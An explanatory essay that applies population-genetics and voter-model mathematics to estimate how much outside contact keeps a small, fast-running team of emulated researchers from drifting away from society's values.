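# How much outside contact keeps a small, fast-running team's culture from diverging

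## What does it mean for a small team to stay in step with everyone else?

A fast-running team is a small group of people, or of minds modelled on people, that lives many subjective years while everyone else lives one. Suppose a team of ten lives a hundred subjective years in one calendar year, a speed-up (S) of 100. If an outsider answers a message the next day, the team waits a hundred subjective days for the reply, so most of what each member hears on any subject comes from the other nine. After one calendar year, the ten have talked among themselves for a century, and their beliefs, norms and values may no longer resemble those of the people they left.

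A well-known rule in population genetics says that roughly one migrant per generation limits how far a small population drifts genetically from the rest, whatever its size. It is not obvious that so little contact would be enough for ideas, and the answer depends partly on what "staying in step" means.

Interest in such teams comes largely from research on AI safety. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart, davidad and jacobjacob discuss a plan to scan human brains and run them as software. Researchers copied this way could work many times faster on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as humans intend. The hope is that a mind of human origin would keep human values more reliably than a language model would. That hope concerns the copy as it starts out, but even a perfect copy would go on learning from whoever is around, as the original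 would have.

A team's values can change without anyone intending it. The team's circumstances may reward some views over others, which produces a directional bias, a steady tendency to adopt one view because of its content or benefits. Members may also have a conformist bias, copying the majority more often than its share would predict. Even without either bias, chance still changes which views are common in a small group.

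### Ten people and one question

A variant is one of the forms that a belief, norm or value can take. *Chapter 1 Unbiased transmission*, part of an online textbook on models of cultural change, uses the example of eating a vegetarian diet or not, with the caveat that real traits are seldom so clear-cut. Neutral drift is change in how common each variant is when no variant is favoured and only chance determines who copies whom.

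Suppose five of a team's ten members approve of reading each other's private notes and five disapprove. Every so often, one member picked at random adopts the opinion of another member picked at random. Five times in nine the two disagree, and the split becomes six to four, with either side equally likely to gain. The next change either restores the tie or makes the split seven to three, again with equal chances. The split keeps changing at random until all ten members agree, and then it stops because nobody is left with the other opinion to copy.

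Physicists who study opinion call this the voter model. *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (Redner, 2018) gives its two main results. The chance that everyone ends up with a given answer equals that answer's share at the start, so three people in a group of ten convert the other seven 30% of the time. The average time to agreement grows in proportion to the number of people. For ten people split evenly, Redner's formula gives about 6.9 rounds, where a round is ten acts of copying, one per member on average. The formula is an approximation for large groups, and an exact calculation for ten people gives an average of 58 acts of copying, or 5.8 rounds (own calculation, assuming nobody copies themselves).

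Agreement takes about twice as long if all ten copy at the same time from the previous round's answers. *Fisher-Wright and coalescence problems* gives Kimura, Watterson and Ewens's formula for this case, which comes to about 14 rounds when the ten start evenly split.

Converting rounds into years requires the length of a cultural generation, the subjective time in which each member, on average, renews a given variant once by copying someone. *Model 1*, the opening lesson of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, points out that such "learning episodes" can follow one another within a fixed group and take much less time than a biological generation. Their length must differ between slang and moral conviction. If members renew their view of private notes once a subjective year, one at a time, a team of ten takes on average about six subjective years to become unanimous, which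 is three weeks on the calendar. If they renew it once a decade, unanimity takes 58 subjective years, or seven months (own calculations from the 5.8 rounds). If they renew it once a decade but all copy simultaneously, the average wait is longer than the team's whole subjective century. Much of the uncertainty about fast teams therefore comes from the length of a cultural generation, which the mathematics does not supply.

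The outside world drifts far less than a small team does. In the simulations of *Model 1*, some populations of 100 become unanimous by chance within 200 generations, while populations of 10,000 rarely do. The average over many runs stays where it began because drift isn't biased in any direction. But a single team is like one run, so its culture will still drift.

Real people change their minds less readily than the people in these models. Redner notes that each person in the basic model has no self-confidence, and that nobody has calibrated that model or its more elaborate variants on social data. When people differ in how readily they change their minds, agreement takes longer, and the most stubborn members control its pace. Unequal influence speeds up agreement. In Redner's extreme case, everyone listens only to one central person. If that person disagrees with all the others, the group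 agrees quickly and has a one-half chance of settling on the central person's answer, however large the group is. The models therefore use an effective N, which is smaller than the headcount when a few people are copied far more than the rest. A team of ten with one revered founder may drift like a team of three or four.

### Contact with the mainland

The island is the small group under study, and the mainland is the much larger population it is in contact with. The contact share, m, is the fraction of the island's copying events in which a member copies an outsider. Multiplying m by the number of members, N, gives Nm, the number of outside adoptions per generation, which is the cultural counterpart of the number of migrants. If a group of ten copies outsiders one time in ten, m is 0.1 and Nm is 1, so on average one member per cultural generation takes the variant in question from an outsider.

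With even a small m, a ten-to-nothing split in the private notes is no longer permanent, because a member who copies an outsider can bring the lost answer back.

Contact with outsiders counts only if someone on the team adopts their views. A team could read the newspapers every morning and hold weekly calls with friends outside, and still have an m of zero on a question if no member ever adopted an outsider's view of it. *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration* (Whitlock and McCauley, 1999) makes the same distinction in genetics, separating dispersal, the movement of individuals, from gene flow, which requires that the newcomer also breeds. The contact share can also differ between questions within the same team, which may follow outsiders closely on physics and ignore them on manners.

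### How large is the difference?

The usual measure of divergence is F, which geneticists write as FST. It is the share of all variation that lies between groups rather than within them, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete difference).

Suppose there are many ten-person teams, and half of all their members approve of some practice. F is 0 if every team splits five to five, and 1 if half the teams approve unanimously and the rest disapprove unanimously. If instead half the teams split seven to three in favour and the rest seven to three against, two people drawn at random from the whole population give different answers 50 per cent of the time, and two drawn from a single team do so 42 per cent of the time (the same person may be drawn twice). Drawing both from one team therefore reduces disagreement by 8 points out of 50, or 16 per cent, so F is 0.16. Whitlock and McCauley's definition,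 the variance of the groups' approval shares divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall share, gives the same figure.

F describes a collection of groups, but here there is only one team. The collection therefore has to consist of possibilities, either the same team run many times over or one team's answers to many unrelated questions on which the mainland is equally divided. A low F means that a team seldom drifts far from the mainland by chance on such a question, though it still could on any particular one.

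### Three senses of "in step"

A team may hold the same variants as the mainland, hold them in similar proportions, or have the same average position. It can match the mainland in one of these ways but not another. Suppose people say that the living should give up "nothing", "something" or "a great deal" for future generations, and we score these answers 0, 1 and 2.

| | Nothing (0) | Something (1) | A great deal (2) | Average |
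|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1.0 |
| Team A | 1 person | 2 people | 7 people | 1.6 |
| Team B | 3 people | 4 people | 3 people | 1.0 |
| Team C | 0 people | 10 people | 0 people | 1.0 |

Team A still includes every view found on the mainland, but its average has moved more than halfway from "something" to "a great deal". Team C has exactly the same average as the mainland but has lost the views at both ends. Only Team B matches the mainland in all respects. Team A's shift is more worrying if the team makes decisions for everyone else, while Team C's loss may be worse if the team's job is to find flaws in an argument, because nobody on it holds the views that would lead to an objection.

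The amount of contact needed differs too. To keep a variant present, someone on the team only has to adopt it from an outsider now and then, after the team has lost it. Keeping proportions similar is harder, because the team continues to drift between these adoptions and each one changes only one person in a team of ten. The average may stay put by luck, as in Team C, but a steady push in one direction will shift it unless contact is strong enough to offset the push.

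The genetic rule achieves the weakest of these things. According to Newman and Tallmon (2001), in *Experimental Evidence for Beneficial Fitness Effects of Gene Flow*, one migrant per generation keeps the same gene variants in all populations in the long run, but their frequencies may still diverge. Mills and Allendorf, in *La regla de un-migrante-por-generacion en conservacion y manejo*, similarly describe the conservationists' rule of thumb as keeping the loss of variation within a population small while letting frequencies differ between populations.

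In Newman and Tallmon's experiment, how much contact was enough depended on what was measured. They raised thirty populations of a wild mustard, each of five plants, and gave them 0, 1 or 2.5 migrants per generation for five generations. When they planted the next generation outdoors, the populations without migrants did worse on four of six measures of fitness, while those with 2.5 migrants did no better than those with one. But the populations continued to grow more alike in form as the number of migrants rose. Only this second result applies to teams, because inbreeding, which caused the poor fitness, has no clear counterpart in a team's opinions.

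However much outside contact a team of ten has, it won't exactly match the mix of views in the society around it. If the mainland is evenly split on a question, ten outsiders picked at random will split five to five only about a quarter of the time, and seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time. Across many teams picked this way, F is already 0.1, and a view held by 5 per cent of the mainland is missing from 60 per cent of the teams (own calculations, for independent random draws). A fair test of a fast team is therefore whether it differs from the mainland more than ten newly chosen outsiders would.

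### One mainland or many islands?

Geneticists use two standard models of migration whose names are easy to confuse. In Sewall Wright's island model, as Whitlock and McCauley describe it, there are infinitely many populations of equal size. Every generation, each sends a fraction m of its members into a common pool and receives the same fraction back, regardless of geography. In the mainland-island model, which Carr (2025) describes alongside it in *Alternative Migration Models*, migrants move only from a large source to the islands, and the model omits any change in the source. An older page of Carr's describes an island next to a mainland under the title "Island Model", so readers can't tell from the name alone which model an author means.

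When two groups exchange members, their relative size determines which one changes more. *Model 7*, a later lesson of the same tutorial as *Model 1*, simulates an exchange between two groups of equal size. If 10 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other start with a variant, both end at 30 per cent. In the simulations, even an exchange of 1 per cent per generation eventually makes two opposite groups alike. If the first group has ten people and the second ten thousand, and they swap members in the same way, both end at 49.96 per cent (own calculation, without drift), so practically all the change happens in the small group. *Island Model of Migration* (Carr 2002) explains that arrivals from a large mainland have a large effect on a small island, while migration in the other direction adds relatively little to the mainland.

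The mainland-island model suits the fast team for this reason, and the team's speed makes it fit even better. The mainland, here the outside world, ages one year while the team lives through a century, so to the team it looks almost stationary. We can therefore treat it as a single fixed target and ask how far the team strays from it.

The model would fit poorly in two circumstances. First, several fast teams might talk more with each other than with ordinary people. Like Wright's islands, they could then stay close to one another while the whole group moved away from the mainland. Second, a research team that produces a century of work in a year may have far more influence than ten people usually have. If the mainland adopts the team's views along with its results, the gap closes because the mainland has changed. A small gap would then be poor evidence that the team had kept its original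 values.

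## Why is one migrant per generation said to be enough?

How far a team diverges from a fixed mainland depends on how often its members copy one another and how often they copy outsiders. Geneticists calculate the balance between the two by tracing copies of a gene back in time, and the same method works for opinions.

### Tracing two views back to their source

Each member of the ten-person team copied their view of reading private notes from someone in the previous cultural generation, who had copied it from someone in the generation before. If two members' chains of copying meet at one teammate, the two agree because their views came from the same person. If either chain reaches an outsider before they meet, the two views have separate origins on the mainland, which is so large that they match only as often as the views of two strangers would.

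F is the chance that two teammates' views trace back to a shared source inside the team. If F is 0.3 and strangers disagree on some question 50 per cent of the time, two teammates disagree 35 per cent of the time, because the 30 per cent of pairs with a shared source never disagree and the rest disagree as often as strangers do.

To calculate F, assume that all N members renew their view at the same moment. Each copies an outsider with probability m, and otherwise copies a random member of the team's previous generation. The chance that both members of a pair copied insiders is (1 − m)². If they did, there is a 1/N chance that they copied the same person, and the trails have met. Otherwise they copied two different people, whose own trails meet with whatever probability F had one generation earlier. Putting this together gives

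F(next) = (1 − m)² [1/N + (1 − 1/N) F]

In a team of ten newly recruited strangers, F starts at 0. With one outside adoption per generation (m = 0.1), it rises to 0.08 after one generation, 0.14 after two and 0.18 after three, and it eventually levels off at 0.30 (own calculation). At that level, contact breaks up shared sources as fast as copying within the team creates them. To find the level for any N and m, set F(next) equal to F and solve:

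F = (1 − m)² / [N − (N − 1)(1 − m)²]

Takahata and Nei (1984), in *FST and GST Statistics in the Finite Island Model*, give an equivalent formula for genes. When m is small, (1 − m)² is close to 1 − 2m, and the expression reduces to

F ≈ 1/(1 + 2Nm)

Genetics textbooks give the version 1/(1 + 4Nm). Animals carry most genes in pairs, so N animals hold 2N copies, and 2N replaces N. Whitlock and McCauley also give the single-copy formula, for genetic material that only one parent passes on. That formula is the right one for ideas if each person holds one answer to a question at a time. *The evolutionary ecology of molecular replicators* credits the backward-tracing method with extending the result beyond paired genes.

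One migrant per generation gives an F of 0.2 for paired genes, while one outside adoption per generation gives an F of one third for ideas. The values differ because an immigrant animal brings two copies of each gene, but a member who adopts an outsider's opinion brings in only one. It therefore takes two outside adoptions per generation to reach an F of 0.2.

### Why the size of the group drops out

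In each generation, the chance that two trails meet is about 1/N, and the chance that one or the other leaves the team is about 2m. With one outside adoption per generation, these chances are one in ten and two in ten for a team of ten, and one in a thousand and two in a thousand for a town of a thousand. Leaving is twice as likely as meeting in both places, so the trails meet before either leaves one time in three, and F is one third in both.

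The blog post *Why only one migrant per generation keeps divergence at bay* explains the same thing forwards in time. Small groups drift fast, but one migrant makes up a large part of the group. Large groups drift so little that one migrant among thousands is enough to offset it.

The table shows the steady level of F for different amounts of contact (own calculations from the formulas above).

| Migrants or outside adoptions per generation (Nm) | Paired genes, 1/(1 + 4Nm) | Ideas, 1/(1 + 2Nm) | Ideas, exact, team of 10 | Ideas, exact, group of 100 |
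|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.01 | impossible | 0.003 |

F falls smoothly as outside contact increases, with no threshold at one adoption per generation. One is in the range where extra contact starts to bring smaller returns. Going from 0.1 outside adoptions to 1 lowers F by 0.5, while going from 1 to 10 lowers it by less than 0.3.

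Size cancels out only while m is small, meaning less than about 10 per cent according to Whitlock and McCauley. A team of ten with one outside adoption per generation is already at that limit. With ten per generation, all its views come from outside and none pass from member to member, so F is 0.

The F in this calculation compares two different members. The definition based on approval shares also allows the same person to be drawn twice, which gives slightly higher figures. *Population structure*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, has a recursion for that definition, with the same steps in a different order. For a team of ten with one outside adoption per generation, it gives an F of 0.37 instead of 0.30. When all views come from outside, it gives 0.1, the figure for ten outsiders picked at random, while comparing two different members gives 0 (own calculations).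 The F used here therefore measures only the divergence beyond what ten random outsiders would show.

The assumption that everyone renews a view at once matters more. If members change their minds one at a time, as in the private notes example, drift is about twice as fast and F is roughly 1/(1 + Nm). One outside adoption per generation then leaves a team of ten with an F of 0.5, and lowering F to one third takes nearly two adoptions per generation (own calculation, assuming nobody copies themselves). Real teams probably fall between these cases, since people reconsider some questions together in meetings and others alone.

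### From Wright's threshold to a conservation rule

The rule goes back to *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* (Wright, 1931), which put the threshold at m = 1/(2N), or one migrant every other generation whatever the size of the group. With less migration, groups tend towards fixation, where chance leaves every member with the same variant. Wright's half a migrant per generation gives an F of one third for paired genes, and one outside adoption per generation gives the same F for ideas. The popular one-migrant rule, applied to culture, is therefore equivalent to Wright's original threshold.

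Later writers doubled Wright's number and often overstated what it achieves. In 1994 a member of an academic mailing list wrote that one migrant per generation is enough to prevent animals from splitting into separate species. Holsinger (1994), in *Re: Time article*, replied that Wright's result is only about limiting the divergence caused by drift. Removing that divergence completely would take an infinite number of migrants per generation (Nm). Holsinger described the threshold as the point where groups stop concentrating at the two extremes and start to cluster around a middle value. Groups can still differ a good deal at that point.

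Conservation biologists adopted the one-migrant rule to decide how many animals to move between isolated populations. Roads and farmland cut wild populations into small groups, whose members then breed with their relatives. Schwartz and Mills (2005), in *Gene flow after inbreeding leads to higher survival in deer mice*, describe the aim as relieving inbreeding while still letting each population adapt to local conditions. The 1993 recovery plan for grizzly bears in the contiguous United States applied the rule, recommending that one animal join the breeding population each generation. Laikre (2016) reports that the European Union's advice on connecting wolf populations also relies on the rule, and traces the rule to work by Franklin in 1980.

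Conservationists wanted populations to stay somewhat different because too much mixing could swamp local adaptations, so an F of 0.2 was a reasonable compromise for them. A team that is supposed to keep its original values may need to avoid local differences, and the rule doesn't show that one migrant per generation is enough for that.

The rule also doesn't guarantee that any particular variant survives. According to *Allelic Richness following Population Founding Events*, it concerns average frequencies once a population has reached equilibrium, not whether a variant is present. A rare opinion could disappear from a team for long periods even if Nm stayed at one.

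Most experimental tests have examined inbreeding. Schwartz and Mills describe studies of fruit flies and houseflies in which one migrant improved the reproduction or survival of inbred populations. In their own experiment, they mated deer mice with their siblings for three generations, then either continued the inbreeding or crossed the mice with unrelated ones. They released 92 mice, including a control group that had never been inbred, into fenced forest plots in Montana. Estimated survival was 0.98 for the crossed mice and 0.93 for the inbred ones. The control mice did worst, at 0.89, so inbreeding alone cannot explain the differences. Because these studies measured health, they don't show how similar the populations remained.

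### What counts as one migrant?

Mills and Allendorf reviewed the rule in 1996 and concluded that one migrant per generation is a desirable minimum, which many natural populations would exceed for good reason. They recommended between one and ten migrants per generation. Most of the later debate has been about the difference between the number of animals in a population and its effective population size.

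Effective N falls when a population's size fluctuates, because the few survivors of a bad year become the ancestors of all later generations. Vucetich and Waite (2000), in *Is one migrant per generation sufficient for the genetic management of fluctuating populations?*, calculated how many immigrants 44 animal populations would need as a result. About 60 per cent fluctuated enough to need more than ten per generation, and about a quarter needed more than twenty.

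A team can have the same problem without losing anyone. Suppose a team of ten has one outside adoption per generation, but in every fourth generation everyone who copies a teammate copies one of the same two people. F then averages 0.48 instead of 0.30 (own calculation). A crisis in which everyone defers to two leaders might have this effect.

The requirement also rises when some members permanently have more influence than others. A second paper by Vucetich and Waite, *Migration and inbreeding* (2001), considered populations whose effective N is a tenth of the headcount, close to the average that Whitlock and McCauley cite for real species. Keeping F at 0.2 then takes four migrants per generation in a population of nine animals and eight in a population of sixty. The requirement levels off at ten in large populations (own calculation). Size does not cancel out in the small groups for which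 people most want a simple rule, because a population of nine, with an effective N below one, needs such a high m that the short formula no longer applies.

The team of ten with one revered founder drifts like a team of three. If a tenth of its copying is from outsiders, its F is 0.59, about twice the 0.30 for a team of ten equals. To bring its F down to 0.30, a quarter of its copying would have to be from outsiders (own calculations from the exact formula).

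In 2004 the geneticist Jinliang Wang defended the rule by counting effective migrants instead of arrivals. The European wolf advice, as Laikre describes it, also refers to one genetically effective immigrant. An animal that fathers a large part of the next generation counts as more than one migrant. Similarly, an outside view may count as several adoptions if the founder adopts it, but hardly at all if its only adopter is a junior member whom nobody copies.

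This definition makes the rule correct in many more cases but harder to apply. A wildlife manager can count the animals released, but counting effective migrants requires knowing which animals bred with each other or, on a team, who listens to whom on each question.

The most recent case is *A Conservation Roadmap for the Anticipated Eurasian lynx (Lynx lynx) Metapopulation in Central Europe* (Rolshausen, Breitenmoser and colleagues, 2026), which models ten scenarios for linking the small lynx populations that conservationists have reintroduced since the 1970s. To limit inbreeding over twenty generations, the newest populations would need at least two effective migrants per generation, and those in the Harz Mountains and the Dinaric region would need more than three. A useful link to the large Carpathian population would require more than ten.

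These numbers are consistent with the formula because the lynx researchers had different targets. They wanted inbreeding to grow by at most 1 per cent per generation and the whole network to reach an effective size above 500. When they raised migration rates without adding many more animals, the network's effective size levelled off sooner, but at a lower value. More mixing makes populations drift together, as several fast teams in close contact might.

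### Which assumptions does a single team break?

Whitlock and McCauley mainly criticise the practice of measuring F in the wild and working backwards to the number of migrants. They simulated a typical study, with five genes and fifty animals from each of ten populations. The true number of migrants was 50, but 95 per cent of the estimates fell between 11 and 283. Anyone inferring a team's outside contact from its answers to a few questions would have the same difficulty. Predicting F from a known amount of contact avoids this statistical problem but relies on the same assumptions.

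The first item on that list is an infinite number of equal populations. A huge mainland is a good substitute because it hardly drifts either, but two teams that had contact only with each other would not meet this condition. Takahata and Nei's calculations include two populations of five animals, each with ten copies of each gene, as a team of ten holds ten opinions. At a migration rate of 0.1, F is 0.18, compared with 0.30 when there are very many populations. The two teams look more alike only because F now compares them with a common pool that is itself drifting.

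The rule also assumes that migrants are a random sample of everyone else. A real team breaks this assumption badly, because its outside contacts are likely to be funders, colleagues in the same field and old friends. Copying them keeps the team close to its contacts, who may be far from the mainland average. Whitlock and McCauley point out that two populations with the same sources of migrants will have a low F even if they exchange none with each other. Two fast teams that report to the same laboratory could therefore agree closely, and an observer might wrongly conclude that neither had diverged from society. Peled (2026) similarly objects that existing genetic theory mostly uses simplified spatial layouts and misses how uneven real migration is. Peled instead treats populations as a network with links of different strengths, and finds that the way a network breaks up strongly affects how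 its genetic measures change.

Contact also has to be constant across subjects, and an average can hide variation. Suppose that in each generation, five members of a team of ten adopt outsiders' views on scientific questions and none do on moral ones. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the average is 2.5 outside adoptions per generation, for which the short formula gives an F of 0.17. The actual F is close to 0 on science and reaches 1 on morals, so it averages about one half (own calculation). Whitlock and McCauley give a similar example with well-connected and isolated populations. Plenty of contact on technical subjects therefore cannot make up for a team's lack of contact on values.

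The rule also assumes that nobody invents anything. Whitlock and McCauley consider mutation a minor problem unless it is frequent compared with migration. On a team that lives a century in a year, new ideas could easily outnumber adopted ones, and F then becomes misleading. Takahata and Nei's formula adds the mutation rate to the migration rate, so invention lowers F just as contact does. If many isolated teams of ten each invented one new answer per generation and adopted none from outside, their F would be about one third, the same as with one outside adoption per generation. But they would eventually share no answers with each other or with the mainland (own calculation, if every invention is unique). A low F is therefore reassuring only if the mainland also has the team's variants.

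The rule assumes no selection, meaning that no variant has an advantage, and this is the assumption most likely to fail for values. Whitlock and McCauley note that selection can easily overwhelm drift when migration is low.

Finally, the formula describes a population that has had time to settle at a steady F. This is unrealistic for many species, because the time needed grows with population size and can exceed the age of the species. A small team settles quickly. By Whitlock and McCauley's formula for the speed of approach, a team of ten with one outside adoption per generation covers half the distance to its steady F in 2.2 generations and 95 per cent in 9.5. A group of 10,000 with one adoption per generation takes about 2,300 generations to get halfway (own calculations, with N in place of 2N). If the team experiences a hundred subjective years per calendar year, and a cultural generation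 lasts one subjective year, 9.5 generations take about five calendar weeks. If a generation lasts ten subjective years, they take most of a calendar year.

Without any contact, F keeps climbing towards 1 instead of levelling off, as lecture notes from the University of Utah show. A team of ten reaches 0.5 in 6.6 generations, while a group of 10,000 would take about 6,900 (own calculations for single copies).

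How the team began also matters until its F levels off. Whitlock and McCauley observe that new populations often have very few founders, which makes them differ from the rest at once. For emulated minds, the extreme case would be a team of ten copies of one person. All their views would come from a single source, so the team would start with an F of 1, and contact with outsiders would make it more like the mainland. At one outside adoption per generation, its F would drop to 0.65 in a little over two generations and eventually reach 0.30, the same as for a team of strangers (own calculation).

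## How different can a team become while the rule is met?

One outside adoption per generation gives a team of ten an F of 0.30, but on any one question the team could be unanimous or split five to five. To compare these outcomes, we need the probability of every possible split.

### The range of possible splits

In each generation, contact moves the team's approval share, x, towards the mainland's share, p, by m(p − x) on average. Chance then scatters x around that point, because ten acts of copying are a small sample.

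Suppose eight of the ten members approve of reading each other's private notes, the mainland is evenly split, and members copy an outsider one time in ten. In one generation, contact lowers the expected share who approve from 80 to 77 per cent, while random variation around that figure has a standard deviation, or typical size, of 13 points (own calculation). Chance therefore has a much larger effect than contact in any single generation. But chance can raise or lower the share, while contact always moves it towards the mainland's, so over many generations the two effects reach a balance.

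*The effect of linkage on establishment and survival of locally beneficial mutations* (2013) gives the formula for this balance, which Wright published in 1940 for an island beside a continent whose gene frequencies stay fixed. In the single-copy case the share follows a beta distribution with parameters 2Nmp and 2Nm(1 − p). The probability of a share x is proportional to

x^(2Nmp − 1) × (1 − x)^(2Nm(1 − p) − 1)

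The first parameter is twice the number of adoptions per generation from outsiders who approve, and the second is twice the number from outsiders who disapprove. The average of the distribution is p however little contact there is. Contact affects only the variance, which is p(1 − p)/(1 + 2Nm).

If the mainland is evenly split, both parameters equal Nm. Below one outside adoption per generation, the curve is U-shaped, so the group is usually close to unanimous one way or the other. Above one, the curve has a single peak in the middle. At exactly one, both exponents are zero, so the curve is flat. Every level of approval from 0 to 100 per cent is then equally likely, so approval is as likely to be between 0 and 10 per cent as between 45 and 55 per cent. A group that only just meets the rule is at this threshold, which Holsinger described.

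The beta distribution is an approximation for large groups, but it is also close for a team of ten. With one outside adoption per generation, each of the eleven possible splits has a probability between 7 and 10 per cent. The team is unanimous about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for ten outsiders picked at random (own calculations, assuming all members copy at once).

When this team becomes unanimous, it stays so for 2.5 generations on average. Any gap between the team and the mainland shrinks by an expected 10 per cent per generation, so it halves in 6.6 generations. A town of a thousand with one outside adoption per generation has the same flat curve, but its contact share is only 0.001, so a gap takes about 690 generations to halve (own calculations). Although the team can move far from the mainland, it returns much sooner than the town, which may stay far away for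 longer than anyone would observe it.

The curve is flat only if the mainland is evenly split. If 10 per cent of the mainland approves, one outside adoption per generation gives parameters of 0.2 and 1.8, and the probability is concentrated near zero. In a large group, there is a 46 per cent chance that fewer than one member in a hundred approves and a 5 per cent chance that more than half do. The curve has a single peak away from the ends only if both parameters exceed 1, which here takes more than five outside adoptions per generation (own calculations).

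### Newspapers that never change their minds

In *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, the physicists Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007) found the same curves by adding "zealots", voters who never change their opinion, to the voter model. With one zealot on each side, every split among the other voters is equally likely. With more zealots on each side, the distribution becomes a bell curve whose width depends on the number of zealots and not on the size of the population. *Opinion models, data, and politics* (2024) treats zealots as sources of information, such as newspapers or politicians. A mainland that hardly changes during the team's lifetime plays the same role.

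The width of the bell shrinks only with the square root of the number of zealots, and the beta distribution narrows in the same way. On an evenly split question, the standard deviation is 29 percentage points at one outside adoption per generation, 11 at ten, and 5 at about fifty (own calculations).

*The multi-allelic Moran process as a multi-zealot voter model* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) gives the exact distribution for a group of any size whose members change their minds one at a time. With one zealot on each side, all eleven possible splits of a team of ten are equally likely. Two of the eleven people each member might copy are then zealots, which works out to 1.8 outside adoptions per generation. One outside adoption per generation corresponds to half a zealot on each side, and *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, mentions a model that allows such fractions. The distribution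 is then U-shaped, and a team that meets the rule is unanimous 35 per cent of the time (own calculations), compared with 15 per cent if its members reconsider together.

A team needs more outside contact on questions with more possible answers. *Local and global ordering dynamics in multi-state voter models* (2022) proves that every split of opinions is equally likely if and only if there is one zealot, someone who never changes their mind, for each opinion. If the mainland is evenly divided among three answers and everyone on the team copies at once, making every split equally likely takes 1.5 outside adoptions per generation. With six answers, it takes three (own calculation). With less contact, the team tends to lose some of the answers.

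A team can also raise its contact share without hearing any more from outside, if each member listens to fewer teammates. Braha and de Aguiar find that zealots have much more influence when each voter listens to only some of the others but can hear every zealot. If each member of a team of ten reads two newspapers, the contact share is 18 per cent when everyone listens to all nine teammates and 40 per cent when each listens to only three (own calculation).

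### Ten values at once

Someone relying on a team would want all of its values to stay reasonably close to the mainland's. Suppose there are ten independent values, the mainland is evenly split on each, and "reasonably close" means within 25 points, so that between 25 and 75 per cent of the team approve of each value. In a team of ten, that is three to seven members.

| Outside adoptions per generation | Large group, one value within 25 points | Large group, all ten values | Team of ten, one value | Team of ten, all ten values |
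|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 48% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 69% | 2.4% | 65% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 90% | 36% | 83% | 16% |
| 10 | 98% | 84% | 89% | 31% |

(Own calculations, from the beta distribution for large groups and from simultaneous copying for the team of ten.)

A group that meets the rule has an even chance of staying close on any one value, but only about one chance in a thousand of staying close on all ten. Typically, about five of the ten will be out of range. Raising contact to ten outside adoptions per generation solves most of the problem for a large group, but a ten-person team still has only a 31 per cent chance of staying close on all ten values. At that level, the team's members copy only outsiders, so more contact of the same kind cannot improve their chances.

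### How far would ten strangers differ?

Ten newly chosen outsiders would produce the 31 per cent in the last row, since they differ from the mainland only through sampling. *04 Genetic Drift*, a set of lecture slides, gives the variance from one round of sampling as p(1 − p)/2N for paired genes. For single copies it is p(1 − p)/N, which is 1/N of the maximum possible variance.

On an evenly split question, the share of people giving one answer has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across random groups of ten and 1.6 points across random groups of a thousand. Under the one-adoption rule, the standard deviation rises to 30 points for a team of ten and 29 points for a town of a thousand. The two have nearly the same F, but the town's divergence is much more remarkable because it is about eighteen times what chance would produce in a group its size, compared with about twice for the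 team (own calculations).

Comparing a team with ten fresh outsiders on a single question gives only weak evidence that the team has diverged. On a question that divides outsiders evenly, about a third of random groups of ten would split seven to three or more unevenly, and a team that meets the rule does so about 71 per cent of the time. Ten independent questions of this kind give much stronger evidence. Random groups of ten are unanimous on at least one of them only 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for a team with one outside adoption per generation (own calculations).

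The right comparison group depends on what we want to measure. Ten researchers recruited from one field would already differ from society on their first day. Comparing them with ten random members of the public would show how much they differ from society, but to measure how much of that difference arose during the mission, we would have to compare them with ten new recruits from the same field.

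### Values that travel together

The ten-value calculation assumes that each value changes independently, which is unlikely. Someone who changes their mind about experiments on animals may also change their mind about eating meat.

If all ten values always moved together, a large group at one outside adoption per generation would have a 50 per cent chance of being close to the mainland on all of them and a 50 per cent chance of being out of range on all of them. If the values were independent, each of these chances would be 0.1 per cent. If they formed two packages of five, each would be 25 per cent (own calculations). The average number of values out of range is five in every case. Correlation makes both complete agreement and complete departure more likely, so it is a greater risk for anyone who can tolerate a few odd opinions in a team but not a wholly different outlook.

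Copying traits in packages can also change how strongly the team drifts. In *Cultural linkage*, Yeh, Fogarty and Kandler (2019) simulated a thousand people with five traits, each with four variants. In every round, each person chose a partner and one trait, and tried to copy that trait along with everything the partner had linked to it. Links formed and broke at random. Diversity was lower than when traits spread separately, partly because larger packages meant more copying per round while the rate of innovation stayed the same. Variants in larger packages also had more chances to spread. When all five traits were linked, they behaved like a single trait.

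In a team, outsiders have much of the effect that innovation had in those simulations, because they bring back lost variants. If outsiders also pass on views in packages, drift and contact speed up equally, and F settles at the same level but sooner. But teammates who live together may pass on whole outlooks, while an outsider passes on only one view in an article or a short call. Suppose a team does a tenth of its copying from outsiders, and teammates pass on five values at a time but outsiders only one. The contact share for each value is then about 2 per cent, and F in a team of ten rises from 0.30 to 0.69 (own calculation from the exact formula). The team would still appear to meet the rule if it were judged by a simple count of conversations.

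Yeh and colleagues warn that the low diversity produced by packages can look like the result of conformity or of a preference for variants with better payoffs. Unusual uniformity in a team would therefore not by itself show that its members felt pressure to agree.

### How quickly does the difference build up?

All the figures so far apply to a team that has been running long enough for F to settle at its steady level. A new team of ten strangers starts with an F of 0, and a short mission may end before F gets near that level.

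In complete isolation, only the 1/N chance per generation that two trails of copying meet matters, which Blythe and McKane, in *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics*, derive in the same way. The chance that the trails have still not met after t generations is (1 − 1/N)^t, so

F(t) = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^t

A team of ten reaches an F of 0.5 after 6.6 generations and 0.95 after 28. If members change their minds one at a time, it reaches 0.5 after 3.1 generations (own calculations).

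With outside contact, F levels off. Adapted to single copies, the formula that Whitlock and McCauley give for the time F takes to get halfway from an old value to a new steady level is

t = ln(1/2) / ln[(1 − m)² (1 − 1/N)]

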